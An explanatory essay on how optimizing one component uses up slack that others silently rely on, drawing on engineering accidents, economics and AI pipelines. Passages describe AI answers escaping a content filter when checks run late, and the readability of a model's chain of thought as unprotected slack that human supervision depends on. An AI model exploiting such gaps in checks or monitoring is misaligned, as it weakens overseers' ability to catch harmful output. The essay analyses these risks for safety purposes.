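# How separately optimized components use up the slack that other components rely on

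## What slack is and how its loss can make a system unsafe

Slack is whatever a part of a system has beyond what its own task currently needs. It may be spare time, spare capacity, stock on a shelf, a second check, a tolerance for bad inputs, or output that people can read even though the next machine in line doesn't need it to be readable. Slack costs money and usually does nothing visible, but some of it keeps the rest of the system safe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that air traffic control is as safe as it is because its designers deliberately kept its parts from interfering with each other. Among other things, controllers keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. An airport that optimized only for landings per hour would have a reason to reduce that separation.

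When different teams improve different parts of a system, each team can see how much slack its own part has, but usually not who else depends on that slack. A team can therefore remove slack and meet its target better than before while making the whole system less safe, even though no part has broken.

### The basic terms

A *component* is a part of a system that somebody builds, tunes or manages separately, such as the mixer, oven or delivery van in a small bakery. A *pipeline* is a chain of components in which each uses what earlier ones produce, as when the mixer's dough goes to the oven and the oven's loaves go to the van. A *local objective* is the target against which people improve one component. The mixer operator's target might be batches per shift, while the purpose of the whole bakery is to sell bread that people can safely eat. Meeting the target usually serves that purpose. When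 it doesn't, the result can be behaviour that Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call "locally adaptive but globally maladaptive".

A van that has room for 300 loaves and carries 200 has *slack* of 100 loaves. Some forms of slack have their own names. A *buffer* absorbs variation between two components. For example, a rack of finished loaves lets the van leave on time when the oven runs late. A *margin* is the distance between a component's operating value and the value at which it fails, so a shelf that carries 120 kg and would collapse at 200 kg has a margin of 80 kg. *Redundancy* is having more than one way to do the same job, such as a second oven, so that the job still gets done if one fails. These forms overlap, since the second oven is also spare capacity, and classifying them exactly matters little.

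Now suppose that the schedule leaves twenty minutes between the walnut loaf and the plain loaf, and that the mixer operator uses the time to wash the bowl, though no instruction requires it. A customer with a nut allergy has eaten the plain loaf for years without harm. Those twenty minutes are *safety slack*, meaning slack whose loss would raise the chance or size of a harmful failure somewhere in the system. The plain loaf's safety depends on *silent reliance*, which is dependence on a property of another component that no one has specified or tested. A manager who closes the gap gets an extra batch per shift, but the operator may no longer have time to wash the bowl, and the schedule doesn't show that this could leave traces of walnut in the plain loaf.

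Much slack, such as the empty third of the van, protects nobody. Equipment added for safety can even cause an accident. Dulac and colleagues recount that at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. A system can also gain or lose slack while its equipment stays the same. In peacetime, the crew of an aircraft carrier can delay or divert incoming aircraft, and Dulac and colleagues regard those options as essential slack. In wartime the crew has to work fast as well as safely, so delaying aircraft is harder.

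### An example with numbers

AI services are also pipelines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. AI systems commonly include a filter that detects and blocks harmful content.

In a simple example of a service of this kind, with invented numbers, one component writes a short answer and another then checks it. Users dislike waiting, so the service sends every answer within 160 milliseconds (ms) of the request, even if the check has not finished. The designers allot 100 ms to writing and the remaining 60 ms to checking.

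In practice, writing takes only 40 ms. Checking usually stays within its 60 ms but sometimes takes 90. Nobody notices the 30 ms overrun, because the total is only 130 ms and the answer still goes out checked. Then the writing team adopts a better model, which takes 95 ms. That is within the team's allotment, the answers improve, and the team's tests all pass. But whenever a check takes 90 ms, the total is now 185 ms and the answer goes out unchecked.

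| | Writing time | Total with a check inside its allotment | Total with a slow check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 ms | at most 100 ms | 130 ms |
| New model | 95 ms | at most 155 ms | 185 ms |

The writing team had been using 40 ms of its 100 ms allotment, which left 60 ms unused, but it could safely use only 30 ms of that. A slow check needs 90 of the 160 ms, so writing has to finish within 70. The remaining 30 ms, from 70 to 100, was safety slack. The new model used 25 ms of it, so the new total exceeds the limit by 25 ms. The writing team had no way to tell the two kinds of slack apart, since both showed up as unused time.

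Ordinary monitoring might not reveal the change either. Most checks still finish in time, so an engineer who watches the average response time sees only a somewhat slower service. The slow checks are probably the ones on long or unusual answers, in which case the answers that go unchecked are also the ones that most need checking.

At least one large commercial service has had a rule that lets late answers out. Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to AI models, passes both the user's request and the model's answer through classifiers that look for harmful content. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes, without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, and the only sign of the missing check is an error message in one of its fields. Microsoft advises developers to look for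 that message, which gives them a chance to hold the answer back. Developers who look only at the success code will treat an unfiltered answer like any other.

### Four conditions

The invented service fails because it meets four conditions at once. In these conditions, A is the component that changes (here, writing) and B is the component that the change harms (checking).

1. B depends on a property of A. Slow checks finish in time only if writing takes no more than 70 ms.
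2. Nothing promises that property. The writing team has undertaken to stay under 100 ms, and nobody ever mentioned 70.
3. People improve A against an objective that omits it. The writing team wants better answers and counts any time under 100 ms as free.
4. No test covers the two together. The writing team tests its model alone, and the checking team has changed nothing and so has nothing to retest.

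If any one of these conditions were absent, the failure would not occur or would be found before it reached users. If checks never took more than 60 ms, the worst total would be 155 ms. A promise of 70 ms would have ruled out the new model. If the writing team's objective had penalized every millisecond above 70, the team would have had a reason to look for a faster model. A joint test would have shown the 185 ms total before release, but only if it included a slow check. An engineer who connected the two components and tried a few ordinary answers would have seen 155 ms or less and approved the change.

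The writing team reduced the checking team's time unintentionally, because its own target did not account for that time. The change also created *tight coupling*, a link between components with so little slack that a disturbance in one quickly reaches the next. The longest a check can take before an answer goes out unchecked fell from 120 ms with the old model to 65 ms with the new one.

### Who is at fault?

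The checking team is the natural one to blame, with some reason, since it alone broke the specification. Allotments let teams work without consulting each other over every change. If the checking team had kept to its 60 ms, the total could never have passed 160 ms, so enforcing that limit from the start would have prevented this particular failure.

But this verdict depends on how the requirement is worded. If the designers had asked for checks that take 60 ms *on average*, and the checking team averaged 50 ms, an occasional 90 ms check would be within the rules. The same answers would go out unchecked without anyone breaking a rule.

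Real accidents often look like that second version. Leveson's *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* describes a safety notice from the US aviation regulator about an aircraft whose stall warning could come late if the stall began while the flaps were moving. Each component met its specification, and the delay came from the way they interacted. Leveson attributes almost all software-related accidents of the preceding two decades to flawed requirements rather than to software that failed to meet its requirements. Software that meets its specification can still be unsafe because the specified behaviour is dangerous in context, because the specification leaves out something that safety needs, or because the software also does things the specification doesn't mention. STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson introduces in *STPA Handbook*, therefore allows for accidents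 in which no component has failed.

One of Leveson's cases resembles the 160 ms service. An F-18 fighter crashed after a mechanical fault caused inputs to reach its computer faster than the programmers had expected, and the software could not handle the load. As in the service, one component depended on the timing of another, although the change in timing came from a fault rather than an improvement.

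Blaming whoever broke the specification is also a poor way to decide how to fix the system. If the checking team were told to stay below 60 ms, it could stop every check at 60 ms. The service would then meet all its allotments, but it would send out some answers only partly checked.

The designers also contributed to the failure by dividing up the whole 160 ms without keeping a reserve, and by choosing to release late answers rather than hold them back. The writing team was entitled to the time it used. The most important thing to fix seems to be that nobody was responsible for knowing both how long a slow check takes and how long the new model takes. Anyone who knew both times could have found the problem by adding them.

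### Other meanings of the word

Business scholars use *slack* differently. In 1963 the organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March defined organisational slack as the gap between the resources a firm has and the payments it must make to hold its coalition of managers together. According to Suzuki (2013), in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, they thought slack steadies a firm. In good years it absorbs the excess, which keeps ambitions from rising too fast, and in bad years it serves as an emergency fund. Other scholars regard slack as wasteful because managers spend it on nice offices and unrelated acquisitions.

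The two ideas overlap, since Suzuki counts excess inventory and excess machine capacity as organisational slack. But Cyert and March were writing about the resources of a whole firm, many of which managers can reallocate as they see fit. The engineering sense concerns one component and its task, and people may not know that the slack is there. For example, a bakery with large cash reserves can still have no spare time in its mixing schedule.

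Slack also has a popular meaning in online essays, where it is a person's freedom from pressing constraints, with enough time, money and attention to turn down a bad bargain or recover from a mistake. People who lose this kind of slack feel the loss themselves. In the 160 ms service, by contrast, the writing team improves its product by using up the slack, and the damage appears in someone else's component.

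### How developers make a language model

Components can rely on one another during a model's development as well as when the finished model runs. Development has several stages, which different companies sometimes carry out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it to reduce its mistakes. Post-training then refines the model for use, partly through further examples and partly through reinforcement learning.

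In reinforcement learning, each output a model produces receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This score, called the *reward signal*, can reflect human judges' preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is right. A reward signal is a local objective in numerical form, and training does not directly protect any property the signal leaves out.

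Many recent models also write out a *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without this step answered "sugar cube". A model with it tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in turn, and settled on the coffee bean. Anyone who reads the text can see which options the model considered. The riddle requires only a correct answer, so the readability of the working is slack in the sense defined above, and a developer who wants to supervise the model may come to depend on it.

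## How components come to rely on each other without anyone saying so

A developer who supervises a model by reading its chain of thought depends on a property that training does not directly protect. Engineers in other fields have long run into this kind of dependence. Component B *silently relies* on a property of component A if B would fail or become dangerous without that property, no specification requires anyone to keep it, and no test would reveal its loss. In the bakery, the plain loaf silently relies on the twenty minutes before its batch.

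With small changes, the bakery example would no longer be a case of silent reliance. If the schedule listed "twenty minutes, for washing the bowl", the dependency would be *declared*, and a manager who wanted the time back would know what it was for. If one power cut could stop both ovens, they would have a *shared cause of failure*. Neither oven needs the other, so the remedy would be a second power supply rather than a better schedule. If the operator had been told to wash the bowl and didn't bother, that would be carelessness, which a supervisor could deal with. With silent reliance, everyone in the bakery can follow every instruction and the customer with the allergy can still end up in hospital.

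It is easy to overuse the idea of unstated reliance in hindsight. Any component depends on a huge number of properties that nobody has written down, so after an accident an investigator can always find one. The properties worth worrying about are those that somebody has a reason to change.

### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, who spent years improving Google's core programming libraries, noticed that even the simplest change to a library could break some distant program. His observation became *Hyrum's law*, a software engineering rule about interfaces, meaning the requests that a program accepts from other programs and what its authors promise in return. A Google book on the company's engineering practice states that once an interface has enough users, the promises no longer matter, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

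The book's main example is a hash table, a common way of storing items so that a program can find them quickly. A programmer who stores the names of five foods and then lists them might get durian, carrot, apple, eggplant, banana. Nobody promises that order, but it may stay the same for years, and some programs come to need it. A library that doesn't need the order itself can still pass items along in that order to another program, whose author gets used to it. Then someone changes the table to make it faster, or to stop attackers who overload it with specially chosen inputs, and the other program breaks. Some programming languages shuffle the order on purpose so that nobody can rely on it. Even so, Google reports that some programs use the shuffled order as a source of random numbers and would break if the shuffling stopped.

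*Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (MaskRay, 2026) describes the same problem inside a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. If part of the compiler depends on the order in which a sorting routine happens to leave equal items, the compiler's output can change from one build to the next. Users also come to depend on the speed they get, even if the interface doesn't guarantee it, much as the slow checks in the 160 ms service came to depend on fast writing.

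Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb from people whose software has a huge number of users, and most of the breakages it predicts are a nuisance rather than a danger. It also doesn't identify the dependent users, so Google has sometimes taken a service offline on purpose to find them, and teams that use another team's model outputs without telling them are hard to trace. Each of the three accidents below required only one dependent component, not a large number of users.

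### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known massive overdoses from the machine between June 1985 and January 1987. Some of the patients died and others were seriously injured.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which need a much stronger beam. Feitelson's summary of *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* attributes the overdoses to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. An operator who corrected an entry quickly could leave the machine set partly for the old treatment and partly for the new one.

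The Therac-20, a predecessor of the Therac-25, had the same software error that contributed to the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. But according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, devices that stop the beam when the settings are unsafe, which limited the error's effects. The designers of the Therac-25 removed such interlocks and relied on the software instead.

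The slack here was redundancy, a second way of preventing an overdose. The software relied on it in that faulty software was tolerable only while the interlocks were there. The manufacturer probably had a respectable reason for removing it, since hardware that repeats what a computer already does costs money and adds parts. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how the manufacturer developed the software and managed the project.

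The interlocks had also hidden the need for them. Whenever they stopped a bad beam, the patient was unharmed, so years of safe treatment looked like proof that the software was sound. Even after the first accidents, the manufacturer remained confident in the software. It could not reproduce the overdoses, assumed that the hardware was at fault, made minor repairs, and declared the machine safer by several orders of magnitude. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, had its machine modified in September 1985 after an overdose elsewhere. In December a patient there developed striped reddening on her hip, but Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until people understood the later accidents.

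The case fits the definition because nobody had declared that this particular software needed the interlocks. The one reservation is that everyone knew what the interlocks were for. Leveson and Turner note that the case is also unusual among software accidents because coding errors played a part. The habit of trusting software has lasted, though. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson observes in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup may fail along with the software it is meant to guard against.

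### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design, especially its software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, the extra running time let the ground crew resume an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more, which a crew did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need this feature. The engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

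The alignment code converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, so a larger value would cause an error. The engineers knew about this type of risk and found seven variables in the code that might cause such an error. They protected only four because they had set a target that the computer should use at most 80% of its capacity. They left the other three unprotected, including the one for horizontal velocity, because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety".

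That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5.

1. At 36.7 seconds the value passed the limit in the backup unit, and that unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which ran the same software, shut down for the same reason.
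3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow and broke apart.

The slack was the margin between the values Ariane 4 produced and the largest value the alignment software could hold. The software relied on this margin. Ariane 5's designers reasonably gave the new launcher a higher initial acceleration and a different path, which removed the margin.

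All four conditions in the 160 ms service example also hold for Ariane 5. The software needed horizontal velocity to build up slowly. Nothing guaranteed that it would, because the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The launcher's designers were pursuing performance. No test covered the software and the trajectory together. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against conditions such as heat and vibration but never against a simulated Ariane 5 flight, and the simulations of the whole rocket used a software stand-in for the unit. The project had originally planned to include the real unit in those simulations but reversed that decision in 1992. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, including it could have revealed the fault.

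The 80% target itself preserved slack by holding a fifth of the computer's capacity in reserve. To protect that reserve, the engineers went without a safeguard elsewhere, so a rule that preserves slack in one part of a system can also use it up in another.

Engineers from several firms had originally discussed the unprotected variables and agreed to leave them unprotected. But the source code recorded no justification, and the volume of documents left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately", from outside reviewers. Nor had anyone fully worked out what values the variable could reach after lift-off. By the time Ariane 5 flew, the engineers' open decision had become an undeclared dependency. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers explicitly state every restriction on the use of such equipment, which would have declared the dependency again.

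### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. On 18 November 2025, most of its core traffic stopped for about three hours, in what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

The trouble began with a machine-learning model that estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file that lists its *features*, the traits it bases the estimate on. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network at once because bots change tactics quickly. The query retrieved a list of a table's columns without specifying the database. That had always been harmless because the account that ran the query had access to the details of only one database.

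At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions so that accounts could also see the underlying tables they already had implicit access to. They wanted to apply limits and permissions to each user separately, so that one bad query would not affect everyone. After the change, the query returned duplicate columns and the file more than doubled in length.

The program that handles requests normally used about 60 features and accepted at most 200. It set aside memory for them in advance, which is faster than allocating it as needed, and the limit also kept the file from using unlimited memory. The new file had more than 200 features, although doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference. The program detected that the file was too long, but it could not handle the error and crashed. An older version, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every request a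 bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real people.

The engineers took a long time to find the cause, partly because they were introducing the permission change gradually, as a precaution. The query therefore produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database ran it. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, describes how the same site might load at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and load again at 11:45. Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack.

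The query relied on its account seeing only part of the database, but nobody had promised to keep it that way. The database engineers then let the account see more, to improve security and reliability. Cloudflare traces the fault to "assumptions made in the past" about what such a query would return.

The outage fits the four conditions less well. The slack was the room for about 140 more features, which the program that handles requests relied on. The narrow view was not really slack, because it wasn't spare time, capacity or anything else that a team would want to economize on. A faulty file used up the room for features by accident, even though the limit of 200 was more than three times normal use, and nobody had traded that room away for better performance. The second condition also fails for the limit, which was no secret because it was written in the code and the code checked it. A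 known limit with bad error handling is closer to an ordinary bug, and Cloudflare's remedies suit that diagnosis. It promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to review how each part of the program fails. The decision to reserve a fixed amount of memory comes closest to optimization against a local objective, since it made the program faster but less tolerant of long files. The outage is therefore good evidence for Hyrum's law but only weak evidence that optimization removes slack.

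### When checkers rely on each other

People can also rely on each other without saying so, especially when two of them check the same work. In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) describes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people and organisations nearly always balance the effort of preparing a task against the effort of doing it. He lists "Will be checked by someone else" and "Has been checked by someone else" among the common excuses for preparing less. If the first of two checkers uses the first excuse and the second uses the other, nobody checks, even though the organisation has two checks on paper and each checker might do excellent work alone.

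Hollnagel calls such shortcuts normal and necessary, not misconduct, and in the vast majority of cases they succeed. One of his examples is a controller's shortened radio message to an arriving aircraft, which takes 3.0 seconds instead of the standard 4.7. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 messages for each, saving one second per message frees more than 11 minutes of radio time every hour. People who drop the extra words are solving a real problem, but they find out only afterwards whether somebody needed those words.

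After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warns that more guards can produce less security. Each guard may relax because there are others, any new recruit might be working for the attackers, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

How much the relaxing matters depends on its strength. Suppose that one guard alone stops an attack with probability 75%. If *n* guards each succeed with probability *e*, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, explains that Sagan's model takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each guard added, and compares it with milder assumptions. The formula gives these results:

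| Guards | No relaxing | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each added guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each added guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | over 99% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Only subtraction produces a collapse, and Bunn finds it implausible, because experienced people around the world protect sites with large guard forces. He adds that a larger force has enough people to require that nobody does critical work alone, which helps against a traitor. But he concedes that no public data show how strong the relaxing is.

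A simulation does not settle the matter either. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan finds that relaxation by itself wastes guards but does not make a site less secure in the end, and that the serious danger comes from infiltrators. The first result follows largely from his assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55% of normal, which means enough extra guards can always make up the loss. With his model's numbers, a force that grows by 20% has only 84% of its original strength (1.2 × 0.7), and one that doubles has 110% (2 × 0.55).

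Real cases are also hard to interpret. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. He may be right, but the reviewers could also have shared a blind spot, for instance if none of them had the job of checking those switches.

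Two checkers can still be better than one, even if each relaxes because the other is there. If each misses one error in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If they relax until each misses three in ten, together they miss nine in a hundred, still slightly fewer than one careful checker who misses one in ten. They do worse than that checker only when each misses more than about 32%, the square root of one in ten. But multiplying the rates is correct only if the misses are unrelated. The backup unit on Ariane 5 was good protection against a random hardware fault, which would probably have struck only one unit, but it could not protect against an error in the software that both units ran.

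## Why separate optimization removes what its targets leave out

Silent reliance does no harm while the property lasts, as with the alignment software on Ariane 4. An accident happens only when something takes the property away. Chance can do that, but there is also an argument that ordinary improvement tends to do it:

1. Components share resources, so time, money or space that one of them uses is not available to another.
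2. The objective for each component names only some of what matters to the whole system.
3. People keep improving the component until some limit stops them.
4. So anything that competes for a shared resource and that the objective leaves out falls to the lowest level the limits permit.

In the 160 ms service, writing and checking share the time, and the writing team's objective includes answer quality but not spare time. If the team keeps using more time to improve answers, it will eventually use its whole allotment, leaving 30 ms too little for a slow check.

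### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) state the argument mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They imagine a person who wants a better world and a robot that makes the changes. A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes, that measure things the person values, and the person's utility, *U*, rises with each one. A constraint stops the robot from raising all the attributes indefinitely, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a *proxy*, a substitute objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and the robot maximizes the proxy.

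Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This outcome can be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal", and if the missing attribute were the empty third of the bakery's van, reducing it to its floor would be right. Their second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. First, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be *compact*, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one missing attribute must have a low enough floor. However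 low a level of utility the person would consider a disaster, some floor is low enough to guarantee that fully optimizing the proxy ends at or below that level.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which takes more effort. It leaves out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement, and well-being, which is much harder. Suppose that the floors are all zero and that the service starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of the other two:

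| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes are real improvements. When diversity is 7 and revenue is 1, giving up a little diversity allows a much larger gain in revenue, because the constraint applies to the squares of the two values. The exchange is even when both reach 5, and after that each gain in revenue requires a larger loss of diversity. But the proxy rises throughout, so a designer who watches only the proxy sees every change as an improvement.

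The final loss here is modest, from 16 to 14.1, because the floors are at zero and zero diversity is only dull. The harm depends on how bad things are at the floor. The floor for washing the mixing bowl is also zero, but never washing it could put a customer in hospital.

The theorem concerns a single robot, but a pipeline has several teams, and one team's objective may omit a quantity that matters a great deal to another team. Spare writing time matters to the checking team, for example, but the checking team cannot protect that time because it does not control how long writing takes.

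### What would prevent the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some changes to this arrangement help. In one, the robot holds every missing attribute constant, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the list of these attributes is long and unknown. It can also rule out any improvement. In the example, if diversity and well-being stay at 7, revenue and engagement are already using everything else.

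The person can instead revise the proxy at regular intervals. Even this guarantees nothing if the robot is allowed to waste resources, because it could destroy a large amount of an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest policy is then to switch the robot off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, the person can guarantee some improvement by always including in the proxy the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use.

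Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. The person names one scarce attribute and one plentiful one, the robot holds the rest constant, and the person then chooses again. In the example, two rounds are enough. Revenue and well-being move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, and then engagement and diversity do the same. But the person has to know all the attributes and how much each one currently matters, and people lack this knowledge when reliance is silent.

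Including every attribute in the proxy is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that the theorem covers only proxies that omit something, although a proxy could include everything in simplified form. The paper gives conditions under which a proxy of that kind can be catastrophic too. In a milder case, if the recommendation service's proxy counts diversity and well-being at a tenth of their true weight, optimization lowers utility from 16 to 15.5. Cross and colleagues also describe an AI agent that sets two railway switches. It ranks three of the four possible settings just as people would, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. Their proofs establish that such proxies can pass a test of similarity to human values, but not how often training would produce one.

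### Paying workers for some of their tasks

Economists had found the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers who must divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A factory worker paid a fixed sum per item may rush the work or mistreat a shared machine.

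Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder to renovate a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work is on time but not how carefully it is done, and work done without any care is worthless. For a fixed fee, the builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours and will divide them as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the homeowner should then offer no bonus for speed. Even a small bonus would make an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care, so the builder would spend no time on care.

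That all-or-nothing result assumes the builder is otherwise indifferent between the tasks, but many real builders take pride in careful work. The more general and more believable finding is that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it.

As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, which own some restaurants and license others to independent owners. The independent owners paid the chain at most 10% of sales. Managers of the chain's own restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit, though the restaurants were otherwise much alike. An owner who neglects a restaurant to raise this month's sales loses part of its long-term value, while a salaried manager would not bear that loss, so strong rewards for selling are less dangerous when they go to an owner. The pattern fits the theory, although it does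 not rule out other explanations.

They also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that neither has to divide their attention between the two kinds. This doesn't help if the workers still share something else, such as a machine that one of them can wear out. In the 160 ms service, separate teams already handled writing and checking, but they still shared the 160 ms.

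### Parts that pass inspection and do not fit together

A component can stay within its specification, and even become more precise, while using up slack that the whole product needs. Suppose a machine contains four parts laid end to end. Each may be up to 0.10 mm too long or too short, and the assembly fails if the total length is off by more than 0.20 mm. If all four parts were 0.10 mm too long, the total error would be 0.40 mm. The designer accepts this risk because errors in different directions usually cancel.

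Suppose each supplier's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.033 mm. The total of four independent errors has a standard deviation √4, or 2, times as large, about 0.067 mm. The failure limit is three standard deviations from zero, so about 0.27% of assemblies fail.

Each supplier then buys a better machine that halves the spread to 0.0167 mm. A supplier can grind down a part that is too long but has to scrap one that is too short, so each also starts to aim 0.05 mm long. The share of parts that pass inspection rises slightly, from 99.73% to 99.87%. But the errors no longer cancel, and the damage depends on how many suppliers have made the change:

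| Suppliers that have changed | Average error of the assembly | Standard deviation of the assembly | Assemblies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 mm | 0.067 mm | 0.27% |
| 1 | 0.05 mm | 0.060 mm | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.10 mm | 0.053 mm | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.15 mm | 0.044 mm | 13% |
| 4 | 0.20 mm | 0.033 mm | 50% |

The designer relied on suppliers to aim for the middle of the range, but the drawing required only that parts be within 0.10 mm. Designers commonly rely on suppliers in this way. According to PTC's *Types of Tolerance Stackup Analyses*, the documentation for a design program, all of the program's statistical calculations assume that manufacturers aim for the midpoint. A supplier who receives only the drawing will not know about that assumption.

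The problem is easy to fix once somebody notices it. If the drawing also required each supplier's average error to stay within 0.025 mm, at most about 0.13% of assemblies made with the new machines' parts would fail, which is better than the original rate. Assigning blame is harder because all four suppliers made the same change, yet the first raised the failure rate by a fraction of a percentage point and the last raised it by 37 points.

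### How work drifts towards the limit of safety

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk, described the same dependence between people in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The firm fails financially if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

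People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers encourage the cheaper variations and workers prefer the easier ones. Together, these pressures move the work away from financial failure and overwork, and so towards the limit of what is safe. A safety campaign can counter this movement, but only while somebody keeps the campaign going.

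Rasmussen explains why people often don't notice danger as they approach it. A hazardous plant usually has several defences, so nothing visible happens when someone breaches one of them. The hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 similarly hid its software error. Under constant pressure to save money, the defences tend to decay together. How close any one person is to an accident then depends on which defences other people have already breached, just as the effect of one supplier's change depended on the other three.

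His main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a vehicle and passenger ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded in and the ship capsized. The British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the death toll as 193, five more than the formal investigation had confirmed that September.

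Rasmussen traces the disaster to decisions in six areas, from the design of the ship and the harbours to the handling of cargo and passengers. The ship was less stable because a shipyard had added equipment that made it heavier, truck companies routinely sent overweight loads, and it carried too many passengers. Managers had also transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change their docking procedure. The crew were short of time, and unsafe habits had developed. People in different departments were each trying to save money, and in their daily work they could not see how their decisions combined.

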